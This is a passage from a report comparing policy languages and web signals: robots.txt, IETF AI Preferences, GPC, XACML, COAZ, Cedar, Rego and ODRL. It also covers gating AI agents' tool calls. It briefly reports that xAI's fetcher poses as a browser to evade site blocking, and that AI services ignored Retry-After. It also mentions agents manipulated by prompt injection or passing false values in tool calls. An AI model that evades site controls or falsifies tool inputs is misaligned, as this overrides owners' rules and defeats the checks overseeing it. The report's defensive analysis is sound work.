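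Some site owners now block bots instead of asking them to follow the site's rules. On newly added domains, one large network's default is to block bots it classifies as agents from pages with adverts. This lets the site enforce its rules, but only if the network recognises the agent. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's fetcher presents itself as an ordinary browser and sends its requests from more than a thousand networks.

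### The IETF's attempt to extend robots.txt

A site can use robots.txt to ask a crawler not to fetch a page, but it can't use it to allow fetching for a search index and forbid it for training. The IETF's AI Preferences working group is writing a vocabulary for rules about how a page may be used. To forbid training, for example, a site would put `train-ai=n` in its robots.txt file or in an HTTP header sent with each page.

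Progress has been slow. The group aimed to have two proposed standards by August 2026, one for the vocabulary and one for attaching it to web content. That summer, the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page listed the attachment draft as expired. The August version of the vocabulary draft, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), carries a warning that its contents "do not reflect consensus", even though the group had already removed the most disputed terms, which concerned search and the output of AI systems. According to minutes published by the IETF (2026), the group makes progress at special meetings but hardly any between them.

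As with Do Not Track, companies with opposed interests have to agree on what a short signal means. The members have also ruled out technical enforcement. Unless a law refers to the finished vocabulary, a company that ignores `train-ai=n` will face no more consequences than one that ignores robots.txt.

### Vaughan's five properties

Thom Vaughan works for the Common Crawl Foundation, which crawls the web and so has to interpret these signals itself. In an individual draft submitted to the IETF in July 2026, Vaughan (2026), in *Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression*, argues that people use "machine readable" for five different properties:

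- *Discoverable*: software can find the statement from the page's address and a general method.
- *Parseable*: a formal grammar determines whether the statement is valid, so all software recovers the same structure from it.
- *Interpretable*: each term has a published definition, so software doesn't have to guess what it means.
- *Actionable*: the statement gives a definite answer about the action that the software is about to take.
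- *Verifiable*: software can establish that an authorised party made the statement and that nobody has altered it.

Vaughan assesses robots.txt and the AI Preferences drafts. The same tests extend easily to the two browser signals, which arrive with the request and so need no searching for:

| Signal | Discoverable | Parseable | Interpretable | Actionable | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Yes | Yes | Yes, about access | For fetching, not for training | Weakly |
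| AI Preferences | Yes, as planned | Yes | Yes | For training | No |
| Do Not Track | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No | Weakly |
| GPC | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the law's definitions | Yes, if the law covers the business | Weakly |

"Weakly" means the recipient knows where the signal came from but has no signature to check. A robots.txt file must come from someone who controls the site. A GPC signal comes with the user's request, though the site can't tell whether the user turned it on or the browser sent it by default.

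The table shows a defect in Do Not Track. A site that wanted to comply could not tell from the signal what it had to stop doing. The table also clarifies the dispute over ChatGPT-User, which is about whether a rule for crawlers covers a fetch that a person requested.

However, a full P3P policy would have scored about as well as GPC. It had a fixed address, a grammar and a defined vocabulary, and a browser could use it to make a decision. The five properties describe whether software can act on a statement. They don't cover whether the statement is true or whether anyone obeys it. Vaughan sets no minimum score, partly so that companies can't cite a missing property as an excuse to ignore a signal they understand.

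### Brevity or legal force?

Brevity seems to help adoption. Vaughan makes a good case for it when discussing TDMRep, whose core is a 1 or a 0 for whether a publisher reserves the right to mine its text and data: "By asking only whether mining is reserved, it essentially stays answerable." Of the 1,895 popular sites that Imperial and colleagues collected, 96% had a robots.txt file, more than had terms of service. P3P never reached more than about a third of the most popular sites. Among advertisers that read any opt-out signal, Aziz and Wilson found that 33% consistently read GPC's single value, compared with 18% for the newest consent string, whose California section alone has 13 fields. That string is also younger, which may explain some of the gap.

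But a short signal can still be ignored. Do Not Track was as short as GPC and failed. Chen and colleagues tested another short signal, Retry-After, which an overloaded server uses to tell a client how many seconds to wait. None of the AI services in the test acted on it.

Signals backed by law have a better record where obeying costs money, though compliance is slow and incomplete. California's act was already in force in November 2022, when so few sites responded to GPC, and half of the sites that researchers can check still don't. Companies sometimes obey without a law, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with GPTBot and ClaudeBot, but they can later decide to stop.

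The main benefit of a short signal is that it makes a law easier to enforce. An investigator can switch on GPC, load a page and watch which trackers run. Daniel Meyerson, a privacy officer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *California Pushes Companies to Bolster Data Sharing Opt Outs*, gives this "easy check" as one reason for the attention to opt-outs. To enforce a P3P policy, a regulator would have had to compare dozens of coded claims with what the company did with its data internally. The GPC check doesn't cover internal data use either, so an investigator watching the page can't see whether a company passes data to a buyer from its own servers.

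## Why did XACML's architecture spread further than its language?

XACML is an access-control standard from the OASIS consortium. Software uses it to decide whether to allow an action, whereas P3P and the web signals depend on the recipient's cooperation. Work on XACML began in 2001, and OASIS approved version 1.0 in February 2003 and version 3.0 in January 2013.

XACML has two parts that engineers can use separately: an architecture, in which an enforcement point gets its verdicts from a decision point, and an XML language for writing the policies that the decision point evaluates. Later systems, including the gates for agents' tool calls, kept the architecture, but most dropped the language.

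The architecture is older than XACML. OASIS took the terms "policy decision point" and "policy enforcement point" from earlier work by two other standards groups, and a 1996 international standard had already described the same two components under different names.

### One request, step by step

Suppose that the travel company uses XACML and its agent tries to refund $150 on booking 4471.

1. Beforehand, an administrator has written the policies and made them available to the decision point.
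2. The enforcement point intercepts the refund and passes it on in the booking system's own format.
3. A translator called the *context handler* turns it into an XACML request. This lists attributes of the subject (the agent), the resource (booking 4471), the action (a refund of $150) and the environment (the date and time).
4. The decision point finds the policies that apply and evaluates them. If one depends on a fact that isn't in the request, such as whether a manager approved the refund, the context handler fetches it from a *policy information point*, here the company's approvals database.
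5. The decision point answers, and the context handler translates the answer back.
6. The enforcement point carries out any obligations attached to the answer, then allows or blocks the refund.

The possible answers are Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no rule covers the request) and Indeterminate (an error or missing information prevented a decision). The enforcement point determines what happens after NotApplicable or Indeterminate. A "deny-biased" one blocks the request in both cases, a "permit-biased" one allows it, and the standard leaves the behaviour of a "base" one undefined. A company that wants to deny by default therefore has to choose a deny-biased enforcement point.

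### Rule (1) in XACML

This is the rule that the agent may refund up to $200, with the long identifiers cut to dots:

```
<Policy PolicyId="refunds" Version="1.0"
    RuleCombiningAlgId="...:deny-overrides">
  <Target/>
  <Rule RuleId="small-refunds" Effect="Permit">
    <Target>
      <AnyOf>
        <AllOf>
          <Match MatchId="...:string-equal">
            <AttributeValue DataType="...#string">refund</AttributeValue>
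            <AttributeDesignator
              Category="...:attribute-category:action"
              AttributeId="...:action-id"
              DataType="...#string" MustBePresent="false"/>
          </Match>
          <!-- a second Match, equally long, for the agent's name -->
        </AllOf>
      </AnyOf>
    </Target>
    <Condition>
      <Apply FunctionId="...:integer-less-than-or-equal">
        <Apply FunctionId="...:integer-one-and-only">
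          <AttributeDesignator
            Category="...:attribute-category:action"
            AttributeId="...:refund-amount"
            DataType="...#integer" MustBePresent="true"/>
        </Apply>
        <AttributeValue DataType="...#integer">200</AttributeValue>
      </Apply>
    </Condition>
  </Rule>
</Policy>
```

The Cedar version in the first section took six lines. In the unabridged XACML version, the function that compares two strings is named `urn:oasis:names:tc:xacml:1.0:function:string-equal`. In the standard's simplest example, a one-sentence rule that anybody with a company email address may do anything takes 39 lines.

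Some of this length has a purpose. The policy gives the type of every value, so software can catch a comparison between a number and a word before anyone uses the policy. An attribute can also have several values, so the author has to write "integer-one-and-only" to require a single amount. OASIS chose XML because it was easy to extend and all the main software vendors supported it.

### When rules conflict

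Suppose the company adds a prohibition on refunds for bookings that its fraud system has flagged. A $150 refund on a flagged booking now satisfies both the permission and the prohibition. In XACML, each policy names a *combining algorithm* to settle such conflicts. Under deny-overrides, one Deny outweighs any number of Permits. Permit-overrides does the reverse. First-applicable uses the result of the first rule in the list that applies.

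| Request | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable, permission listed first | First-applicable, prohibition listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150, booking flagged | Deny | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| $150, error in the fraud check | Indeterminate | Permit | Permit | Indeterminate |
| $300, booking not flagged | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable |

Nobody can tell what an XACML rule does by reading it alone, because a prohibition that decides the outcome under one algorithm can have no effect under another. Another problem is that none of the three algorithms returns a Deny for the $300 refund, even though no rule permits it, so a permit-biased enforcement point would pay it. OASIS addresses this with a further algorithm, deny-unless-permit, which turns every result except a Permit into a Deny. Used alone, it would let the permission override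 the fraud rule, so the company should wrap it around a policy that uses deny-overrides.

XACML 3.0 has eight algorithms for combining the decisions of different rules, plus four kept for compatibility, and users can write their own. This flexibility helps when several parties set rules for the same record, such as a patient and a hospital. But it makes policies harder to read, and Cedar uses a single fixed method instead.

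### Obligations

An XACML policy can attach an obligation to its decision. In OASIS's example, a doctor may write in a patient's record if the patient gets an email about it. The decision point returns Permit with an instruction to send the email, and the instruction includes the address and text. The enforcement point may open the record only if it can interpret and carry out the instruction, and will do so.

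However, the decision point can't check that the email went out. Anderson, an engineer at Sun Microsystems, explained to the committee that the decision point "just collects obligations". *XACML 3.0 Obligations*, a 2012 exchange on an OASIS mailing list, adds that the decision point can't detect when the enforcement point is unable to comply. Another message in the exchange counters that the enforcement point can't check the decision point's work either. Each component does have to trust the other. But while "Permit" means the same thing everywhere, OASIS defined no standard obligations, so the policy's author and the operator of each enforcement point have to agree privately on what "send an email" involves. An enforcement point from another supplier wouldn't recognize the instruction and would have to refuse the doctor access.

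Refusing access can also do harm. Polar, in *Obligations rear their ugly head*, objected to this requirement in XACML 2.0 after a weekend with a parent in the operating room. If the hospital's email system had been down, a compliant enforcement point would have kept earlier X-rays from the surgeon because it couldn't notify the patient. Polar was willing to install an XACML decision point but not a compliant enforcement point.

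The standard's wording also leaves a gap. A base enforcement point that receives a Deny with an obligation is to deny access only if it can carry out the obligation. Dent, in *Obligations*, took this to mean that an enforcement point that can't carry out the obligation permits access. On that reading, if the travel company's policy refused a refund and required the attempt to be logged, the refund would go through if the log server was down. The standard's background section requires enforcement points to deny access in such cases, but that section isn't binding. A deny-biased enforcement point avoids the problem.

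Obligations of this kind can't fully express the booking agent's rule (4), that it must tell the privacy officer within an hour if customer records leave the company. An XACML obligation comes only with the answer to a request. If the records leave by a route that no enforcement point covers, there is no request and so no obligation.

### The 2013 dispute

Four months after OASIS approved version 3.0, Forrester, a research firm that advises companies on technology, predicted that XACML was "largely dead". It gave seven reasons:

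- Few large companies had adopted it, and many had written their own authorization engines.
- It suited a company that managed all its users centrally, but companies increasingly dealt with outsiders.
- When the decision point refused a request, the application often couldn't find out why.
- In the cloud, the link between the enforcement point and a distant decision point was too slow.
- Major software vendors didn't support it, and there was no library for building enforcement points.
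- Companies would have had to rewrite their existing applications to ask a decision point for permission.
- OAuth, a simpler protocol for giving apps limited access to an account, was winning on mobile phones.

Only the point about OAuth is close to a complaint about the notation. Most of the others would apply to any system that moves decisions out of the application, whatever its policy language.

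Gartner, a rival firm, replied in *Anyone can kill off a protocol a.k.a. XACML isn't dead* that Forrester had confused the language with the practice of making access decisions outside the application. It said companies had done this for decades with mainframe products such as IBM's RACF and would continue with or without XACML. Gartner also defended the language as a neutral format that software could translate into the local rules of systems such as Windows. It expected vendors to combine XACML policies with companies' existing enforcement points, and forecast that by 2016 this combination would meet 80% of the need for fine-grained access control.

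KuppingerCole, a third firm, mostly sided with Gartner. Its *Another dead body in IT* accepted that adoption required changes to applications and to developers' habits, but warned that without a standard, a company could tie all its applications to one vendor's interface for 30 or 40 years.

*Authorization* (2013) gives the most convincing account. Its author had hoped XACML would become as common as Microsoft's Active Directory, and had worked at Credit Suisse, which paid for the prototype of Securent, one of the first major XACML products. A bank with thousands of applications wants one language for all of them, but a vendor with a single product gains little by supporting it. Few vendors did, so banks had less reason to buy XACML products. Active Directory avoided this problem because companies needed it for Windows desktops anyway, whereas XACML had no such "killer app". Many applications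 also needed only simple checks, and the whole market lost momentum after Cisco bought Securent. Companies then built in-house services that were good enough.

This explains much of why the architecture spread further than the language. A company that puts a decision point behind its own applications benefits immediately, even if it invents its own policy language. A shared language is worth adopting only once other companies' products can read it. The in-house engines that Forrester counted against XACML often used the same architecture without the standard.

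### How much people used it

XACML policies sit inside company networks, so researchers can't count them from outside as Cranor's team counted P3P policies. The evidence of XACML's use is therefore indirect. OASIS's *XACML References, Version 1.22* lists conference talks from 2005 on building XACML into Globus, a toolkit for sharing computing power between institutions. Oracle's *OASIS XACML Schema Reference* documents version 2.0 for the company's customers. KuppingerCole named products for externalised authorization from Oracle, IBM, Quest and Axiomatics.

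Vendors have disagreed about how far XACML spread. Axiomatics, which sells XACML products, describes the standard as "widely adopted by governments and critical infrastructure worldwide". Helemski's *XACML* (2017), a post on the blog of another vendor, PlainID, insisted that the standard was alive but conceded that it had "yet to achieve widespread adoption". That concession deserves more weight because it went against the writer's own interest, and it came a year after the date of Gartner's 80% forecast. XACML seems to have kept a niche among large organisations with complicated rules. Gartner's *Should I Use OPA, OAuth, Zanzibar, Cedar or XACML* (2024) still listed it among five options.

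### Shorter notations

ALFA, the Abbreviated Language for Authorization, expresses XACML policies in a form closer to ordinary program code. Rule (1) would look roughly like this, once the company has declared the attributes and their types elsewhere:

```
policy refunds {
  target clause agentId == "booking" and actionId == "refund"
  apply denyOverrides
  rule smallRefunds {
    target clause refundAmount <= 200
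    permit
  }
}
```

ALFA removes most of XACML's verbosity, but it never got past the draft stage at OASIS. In *ALFA 2.0*, Brossard, Clymer and Dimitrakos (2024) blame its close tie to XACML. Policies had to be translatable between the two languages in both directions without loss, which made ALFA's grammar more complicated than necessary. They proposed a successor without that tie and submitted a draft to the IETF. The draft expired in January 2025 with an introduction but no grammar.

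OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026) defines the policy model without tying it to XML or any other syntax. XACML 4.0 is the XML form of that model, and there is also a JSON form. OASIS's *Help Guide the Next Generation of XACML* says the changes are meant to make policies shorter and easier to read. Policy writers can write "string" in place of a long identifier and reuse a variable across policies. Obligations become one kind of "notice", and advice, which an enforcement point may ignore, becomes another.

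The drafts went out for public review after a unanimous vote in February 2026. The committee's three voting members were its chair and the drafts' two editors, according to OASIS's *Minutes for 17 February 2026 TC Meeting* (2026). The new version's shorter syntax deals with the complaints about notation but gives software vendors no new reason to support the language.

### Standardising only the question

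*Authorization* had pointed out in 2008 that XACML also lacked a standard way for an application to connect to a decision point, although it had a format for policies. An open programming interface followed in 2009, but by 2013 it had not rescued the language.

The OpenID Foundation, best known for a standard that lets people log in to one site with an account from another, has now standardised the exchange described in the first section, without a policy language. Jordan (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, reports that members approved the standard in January 2026 by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions. It reduces XACML's four answers to two, and because an error counts as a refusal, an enforcement point no longer needs a bias towards permitting or refusing.

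A vendor can support this interface without choosing a policy language, and a company can replace its decision point without changing its applications. That removes part of the lock-in that worried KuppingerCole, but a company that moves to an engine with a different language still has to rewrite its policies. There is little evidence of adoption so far. OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN shows enterprise readiness at Gartner IAM Summit* quotes Gartner's advice to adopt such standards, but that advice isn't evidence that companies use them.

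### The mapping for agents' tool calls

The first section's example of Alice and the customer record came from a draft called COAZ, which standardises how a gate turns a tool call into a question for the decision point. It covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which agents find and call tools on other servers. The tool's definition includes a mapping that any gate can read. In the format that Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, published in July, a mapping for the refund tool could be:

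```
"evaluation": {
  "subject":  {"type": "identity", "id": "$token.sub"},
  "action":   {"name": "$tool.name"},
  "resource": {"type": "booking", "id": "$params.bookingId"},
  "context":  {"agent": "$token.?client_id",
               "amount": "$params.amount"}
}
```

The gate replaces each expression that starts with a dollar sign, taking "token" values from the access token and "params" values from the model's tool call. The decision point would receive a request from the agent, acting for a named person, to refund $150 on booking 4471.

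The Cedar rule in the first section would not match this request, because the rule treats the agent as the subject, while in the request the person is the subject and the agent is part of the context. Both arrangements are reasonable, but the company would have to rewrite its rule. In *Updated COAZ proposal*, De Medeiros (2026) raised a related objection in March that the draft set no standard names for actions or resource types and covered only tool calls. Tulshibagwale (2026) answered that the tool's name serves as the action by default and that only tools matter for most MCP servers. The July drafts add a default mapping for every kind of MCP message.

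Whoever writes the mapping also controls what information the decision point receives. In an example from the February draft by Tulshibagwale and Olivier, a mapping for bank transfers labels any amount above 10,000 as "high" sensitivity and sends the label without the amount. The decision point then could not enforce a policy with a limit of 5,000. The tool's provider writes the mapping, so a bank that uses someone else's tool may find that the provider has already decided part of the bank's policy.

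Under the February draft, a tool must not run if the gate can't build the question or reach the decision point. A tool that copies a file needs permission to read the original and to write the copy, and one refusal stops it. But older software ignores the mapping, and if no gate on the route reads it, nothing consults the decision point.

The objection that probably hurt XACML most was that applications had to be rewritten to use it. This doesn't apply to agents, because a tool call is already a structured request, and a gateway can intercept it without any change to the agent or the tool's internal code. The approach is still new, and the July texts are drafts, as is a companion proposal from the OpenID Foundation (2026) for actions that need someone's approval first.

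## What did Cedar and Rego change?

Cedar and Rego keep XACML's split between a decision point and an enforcement point, but replace its XML with much shorter rules. The company Styra created Rego, the older of the two, for Open Policy Agent (OPA), a free, general-purpose decision point. In 2018 Styra donated OPA to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source software for running services in the cloud. Amazon built Cedar for the narrower job of deciding who may do what in an application.

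Rego's designers made it expressive enough to state almost any rule about structured data, while Cedar's designers left a lot out so that a solver can prove facts about its policies.

### Cedar's rules

Every Cedar policy starts with `permit` or `forbid`, followed by the principal (whoever is acting), the action, the resource and any conditions. The conditions can use attributes of the principal and the resource, and also the context, which holds other facts about the request, such as the time.

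The Cedar version of rule (1) in the first section capped each refund at $200, so the agent could pay several on one booking. If the booking system also supplies the total refunded so far, the company can cap the whole booking. It can also add the ban on refunds for flagged bookings:

```
permit(
  principal == Agent::"booking",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
)
when { context.amount + resource.refunded <= 200 };

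forbid(
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
)
when { resource.flagged };
```

Cedar has one fixed way of combining these rules, where XACML offers a dozen. It refuses a request if any `forbid` applies or if no `permit` does. Cedar therefore refuses a $150 refund on a flagged booking and a $300 refund on any booking. The order of the rules makes no difference, because evaluating one can't affect another. Cedar has no general loops, so evaluation always finishes.

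One weakness of the fixed method is that Cedar leaves a policy out of the decision if it hits an error while evaluating it. Suppose the fraud system is down and the application sends the booking without its `flagged` attribute. The missing attribute causes an error in the prohibition, so Cedar skips the prohibition and allows the refund. XACML's deny-overrides would have returned Indeterminate. The company can avoid this by moving the check into the permission, as `&& !resource.flagged`, because then the error removes the permission instead. Cedar also reports which policies failed, so the enforcement point could refuse any request that produces an error.

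Cedar's optional validator catches many such mistakes in advance. The company writes a schema listing the attributes of a booking and the actions that apply to it. The validator rejects a policy that misspells an attribute or reads an optional one without checking that it exists. Some errors get through. Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines*, which presents tests by the security firm Doyensec, marks Cedar as failing to catch arithmetic overflow and missing records.

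### From rules to formulas

The first section described a solver that searches for a request that breaks a rule. Cutler and colleagues built a compiler that turns Cedar policies into formulas for such a solver:

1. It represents each part of the request as an unknown. The refund amount becomes an unknown 64-bit integer, and `flagged` becomes an unknown function that gives true or false for each booking.
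2. It turns each policy into a formula about those unknowns. The policies allow a request if at least one `permit` formula is true and no `forbid` formula is.
3. It adds constraints that exclude impossible data, such as two teams that each belong to the other.
4. It passes all this to the solver, along with the question.

The third step was difficult because a constraint about every possible team takes the formula outside the logic in which a solver can always reach an answer. Without the constraints, though, the solver would report counterexamples that could never occur. Cutler and colleagues noticed that any one policy refers to only a few teams, users or resources, so it is enough to state the constraints for those.

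Their example of an equivalence check uses the to-do-list application. Under the original policies, any user may create a list or view the lists she owns, but interns may not create lists. A programmer tidies this into a single rule under which any user may do either, unless she is an intern. Write *c* for "the request is to create a list", *v* for "the request is to view one's own lists" and *i* for "the user is an intern". The two versions allow a request when these formulas are true:

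```
old:  (c or v) and not (i and c)
new:  (c or v) and not i
```

The solver looks for values that make one formula true and the other false. The formulas agree if *i* is false, and both are false if an intern tries to create a list. They differ when an intern asks to view her own lists, because *i* and *v* are then true and *c* is false, which makes the old formula true and the new one false. The solver returns this as a concrete request, in which a user called aaron on the interns' team asks for the lists he owns. Once the programmer limits the exception to creating lists, the solver finds no difference, which proves that the versions are equivalent.

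On three sample applications, translating and solving such a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average. That is quick enough to run the check every time someone edits a policy, although the samples were small.

The check is useful because people misjudge what an edit does. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a rule that allows bulk discounts on 50 or more items, except for limited editions. Someone changes the exception to cover only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The solver reports that the policy has become more permissive, even though the extra condition looks stricter, because an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount.

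### What a proof covers

A proof about a Cedar policy covers every request and all the data that fit the schema, so it can stop being valid when the schema changes. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, one rule allows writing to a code repository and another allows sorting its bug reports. Merging them into one rule for any action "in" that pair allows the same requests at first. If a developer later adds a new kind of action under "writing", only the merged rule allows it, so the company has to check again whether the two versions are equivalent.

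The solver also checks only the properties that someone specifies. The refund rule above permits a refund of minus $500, which a badly written booking system might process as a charge to the customer. A proof that no refund takes a booking over $200 would not reveal this. Someone has to think to check that every permitted amount is positive.

Cutler and colleagues wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that a `forbid` always overrides a `permit` and that nothing is allowed without a `permit`. These proofs cover the model, but the engine that makes the decisions is a separate program. To check that the two match, they run both on huge numbers of random inputs and compare the answers. This testing had found nearly two dozen bugs by 2024. It is good evidence that the engine follows the model, but weaker than a proof.

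### Rego

Rego extends Datalog, a query language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. In Rego, the company could write the refund limit like this:

```
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.agent == "booking"
  input.action == "refund"
  input.amount + already_refunded <= 200
}

already_refunded := sum([r.amount |
  some r in data.refunds
  r.booking == input.booking
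])
```

Here `input` is the request and `data` is whatever the company has loaded into OPA. The last rule finds all past refunds for this booking and adds them up. Cedar can't do this, so the application has to work out the total and supply it. With OPA, the company still has to keep OPA's copy of the refunds up to date. When users named missing integrations in Open Policy Agent's *2025 OPA Community Survey*, they most often asked for better ways to handle outside data.

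Styra's *Comparing OPA/Rego to AWS Cedar and Google Zanzibar* lists other rules that Cedar can't express. A Rego policy can return something other than allow or deny, such as an instruction to redirect network traffic or a message explaining a refusal. Policy writers can also define their own terms. A network engineer can write a rule that the salary-reporting program may contact a certain database, and have another rule work out their internet addresses.

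This freedom makes Rego easier to get wrong. Rego has no built-in concept of permission or refusal, so the example above denies by default only because its author wrote `default allow := false`. Without that line, a request that no rule covers produces no result, and the enforcement point has to decide how to treat it. A rule that reads a missing value also produces no result, which several people in OPA's survey found confusing. If that rule is a prohibition, it has no effect, much like the prohibition that Cedar skips.

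Rego is also much harder to analyse. No procedure can decide, for every pair of Datalog programs, whether they are equivalent, and Cutler and colleagues conclude that an analyser for Rego would be difficult to build. A company can test its Rego rules on many requests, but it can't rely on a solver to find the intern's missing permission.

Doyensec's tests are weak evidence that Rego is riskier than Cedar. Rego failed 18 of the 27 tests and Cedar failed 4, but many of the results are predictions rather than actual runs. Rego also failed a speed test with 1,000 sets of data but passed the same test with 100,000. Teleport, which paid for the work, had its own product in the comparison. Doyensec discourages people from using the results to rank the languages.

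### The speed comparison

Cutler and colleagues compared Cedar's speed with that of Rego and OpenFGA. OpenFGA is an open-source system modelled on Zanzibar, which Google uses for permissions in its own products. It stores relationships, such as "Alice owns this folder" and "this document is in that folder", and follows them to decide whether Alice may edit the document. This suits file sharing but is a poor fit for the travel company because, as Styra points out, Zanzibar's model has no arithmetic, so it can't express a $200 limit.

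The team wrote three applications in all three languages and timed 100,000 random requests at each size. Averaged over the sizes, Cedar's median time was 28.7 to 35.2 times faster than OpenFGA's and 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego's, depending on the application. For the one modelled on Google Drive, the median times in microseconds were:

| Users, groups, documents and folders | Cedar | OpenFGA | Rego |
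|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of each | 4 | 89 | 76 |
| 50 of each | 5 | 219 | 676 |

Most of the team worked at Amazon, and the test favoured Cedar. All three applications depend on chains of membership, such as a user in a team that belongs to a larger team. Cedar and OpenFGA support these chains directly, while the Rego version had to search the whole network for each request. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that Rego scales far better if the application works out the memberships beforehand, though this moves part of the rules out of the policy.

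Rego's supporters mostly defend it on grounds other than speed. Styra's comparison, for example, is about what the languages can express. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Performance* recommends a restricted part of Rego that runs in nearly constant time when decisions have to take about a millisecond. Capital One's *Optimizing OPA performance* describes making a policy 99% faster by storing its data as objects instead of arrays. A skilled author can therefore remove much of Rego's speed disadvantage, but has to know techniques that a Cedar author doesn't need.

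The speed difference hardly matters for agents. Even the slow Rego version usually returned a decision in under a millisecond, and a language model typically takes far longer to produce a tool call. The stronger argument for using Cedar as a gate is that a solver can check its rules.

### Why companies adopted them

OPA's best-known use is in Kubernetes, which runs a company's programs across many machines. The programs come packaged in *containers*. To start one, an engineer sends a request to a central server, which can consult a decision point before accepting it. This step is called *admission control*. The travel company could use this rule, adapted from an example by Styra:

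```
deny contains reason if {
  pod := input.request.object
  input.request.kind.kind == "Pod"
  some c in pod.spec.containers
  not startswith(c.image, "travel.example/")
  reason := concat(" ", ["Not from our store:", c.image])
}
```

A "pod" is a group of containers that run together. The rule checks each one and rejects any that doesn't come from the company's own store, with a message explaining why to the engineer.

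The company that writes this rule also runs the server that enforces it, and suffers the damage if a malicious container gets in. The company has nothing to gain from a false policy, whereas a website could use a false P3P policy to get its cookies accepted. It also benefits without waiting for anyone else to adopt Rego. Kubernetes already had a place to plug in a decision point, so nobody had to rewrite their applications. The need for such rewrites had been one of the main objections to XACML.

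CNCF (2026) surveyed more than 400 developers and rated three of 18 security tools "adopt", including OPA. Of the developers who had used OPA, 82% gave it four or five stars for usefulness. These ratings measure opinion more than use. Styra claims more than 4,000 user organisations, including half of the Fortune 100, but it has an interest in reporting a high number. In OPA's own survey, some users reported that their teams struggled to learn Rego, and some called the Kubernetes version, Gatekeeper, overcomplicated for simple rules.

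Cloud access rules are similar. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each have a policy language in which customers state who can reach their data and machines. The customer writes the rules and bears most of the loss if they are wrong, while the provider enforces them as part of the service. By 2018, Amazon's researchers were using solvers to check these rules for mistakes. Cedar's structure of principals, actions and resources resembles that of Amazon's older language.

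Cedar is less widely adopted than OPA. AWS's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project* names Cloudflare, MongoDB and two smaller companies as adopters, besides Amazon's own services. Sandbox is the first of CNCF's three stages, and OPA has reached the last. Styra complained that Cedar came as a library without an official server, so companies that didn't want Amazon's paid service had to build the rest of the decision point themselves.

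People with the right incentives still make honest mistakes, and there is little evidence on how often they do so in these languages. Cutler and colleagues cite a 2023 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, four of which are faulty access checks. Because the list covers program code, it supports moving access rules out of the code, but it isn't evidence that people make fewer errors when they write those rules in Cedar or Rego.

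### Cedar for agents' tool calls

Amazon's AgentCore Policy, which controls agents' tool calls, uses Cedar. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its release in thirteen regions on 3 March. Once a company attaches its policies, the gateway in front of its tools blocks any call that no policy permits.

AWS argues that security engineers should treat the language model as untrusted, because it can produce harmful actions or be manipulated by prompt injection despite the rules in its system prompt. Checks inside each tool are more reliable than prompt rules, but they become hard to audit as the number of tools grows. Asking a person to approve every action leads to fatigue. AWS therefore wants a single set of rules outside the agent. It considers ordinary language too ambiguous for writing these rules and programming languages such as Python too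 hard to analyse.

Amazon runs the solver when a company attaches its policies. Suppose one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each looks reasonable alone, but the second blocks every refund that the first permits. The solver detects the conflict, and the gateway rejects the policies with an explanation. Amazon also uses the solver to check policies that a language model has drafted from an English description.

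The gateway also works out which tools the policies would never allow and leaves them off the list it gives the agent. The agent is unlikely to try to call a tool that isn't listed.

These are good reasons to prefer Cedar to Python or English. But AWS doesn't compare Cedar with Rego, which could also run outside the agent and could add up past refunds itself. Amazon's choice makes sense if a company values proofs about its rules more than the ability to write complicated ones. A company with many tools and several policy authors probably should value the proofs more.

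The gate still depends on details the model supplies, as with the customer and case numbers in the first section. AWS gives the example of a discount for platinum customers who order at least 50 items, where the number of items comes from the tool call. If the model writes 50 for a platinum customer's order of 5, the policy permits the discount, so the tool has to check the number against the actual order.

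## How did ODRL become a standard without a formal semantics?

ODRL, the Open Digital Rights Language, is for terms that one organisation sends to another, such as the conditions on which a newspaper may print an agency's photograph. A company that writes Cedar or Rego rules usually also runs the software that evaluates them, but the two organisations exchanging ODRL terms may use different software, and both programs need to interpret the terms in the same way. A *formal semantics*, a mathematical definition of what each policy permits and requires, would settle which interpretation is right, but ODRL became a W3C standard in 2018 without one.

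### From copy protection to contracts

ODRL began in 2000 as a language for digital rights management (DRM), software that stops people from copying or playing content except on the seller's terms. The Open Mobile Alliance, a phone-industry body, adopted version 1.1 to protect music and video on mobile phones, where the phone's software enforced the terms. In *A Future Path for ODRL*, Iannella (2026), who edited the early versions and now co-chairs the W3C community group that maintains ODRL, recalls this period as one of "DRM Wars" and patents.

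Copyright and Technology's *World Wide Web Consortium Embraces ODRL Rights Language* (2018) attributes ODRL's later acceptance partly to a change in how people used it. Businesses found it useful for telling each other about rights they enforced by contract, without DRM. These uses also supposedly fell outside the patents claimed by the company ContentGuard. The community group took over ODRL in 2011, and W3C set up a formal working group in 2016. In February 2018, ODRL became a Recommendation, W3C's term for a finished standard.

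The move to contracts probably made the missing semantics easier to tolerate. If two companies disagree about what a policy means, their lawyers can settle it, but a program has to allow or refuse a request with no one to interpret the policy for it.

W3C's approval process didn't require a formal semantics either. Before ODRL could advance, W3C required at least two independent implementations of each feature, and it counted an implementation only if the feature changed the software's behaviour. The published criteria did not require two implementations to give the same answer. The lack of a formal semantics was already well known by then, as researchers had been publishing attempts to formalise ODRL since 2004.

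### The model

An ODRL policy is a group of rules, each of which is a permission, a prohibition or a duty. A rule names an action, such as "play" or "print", and usually an *asset*, the thing the action affects. It can also name two parties, the *assigner* who issues the rule and the *assignee* who receives it.

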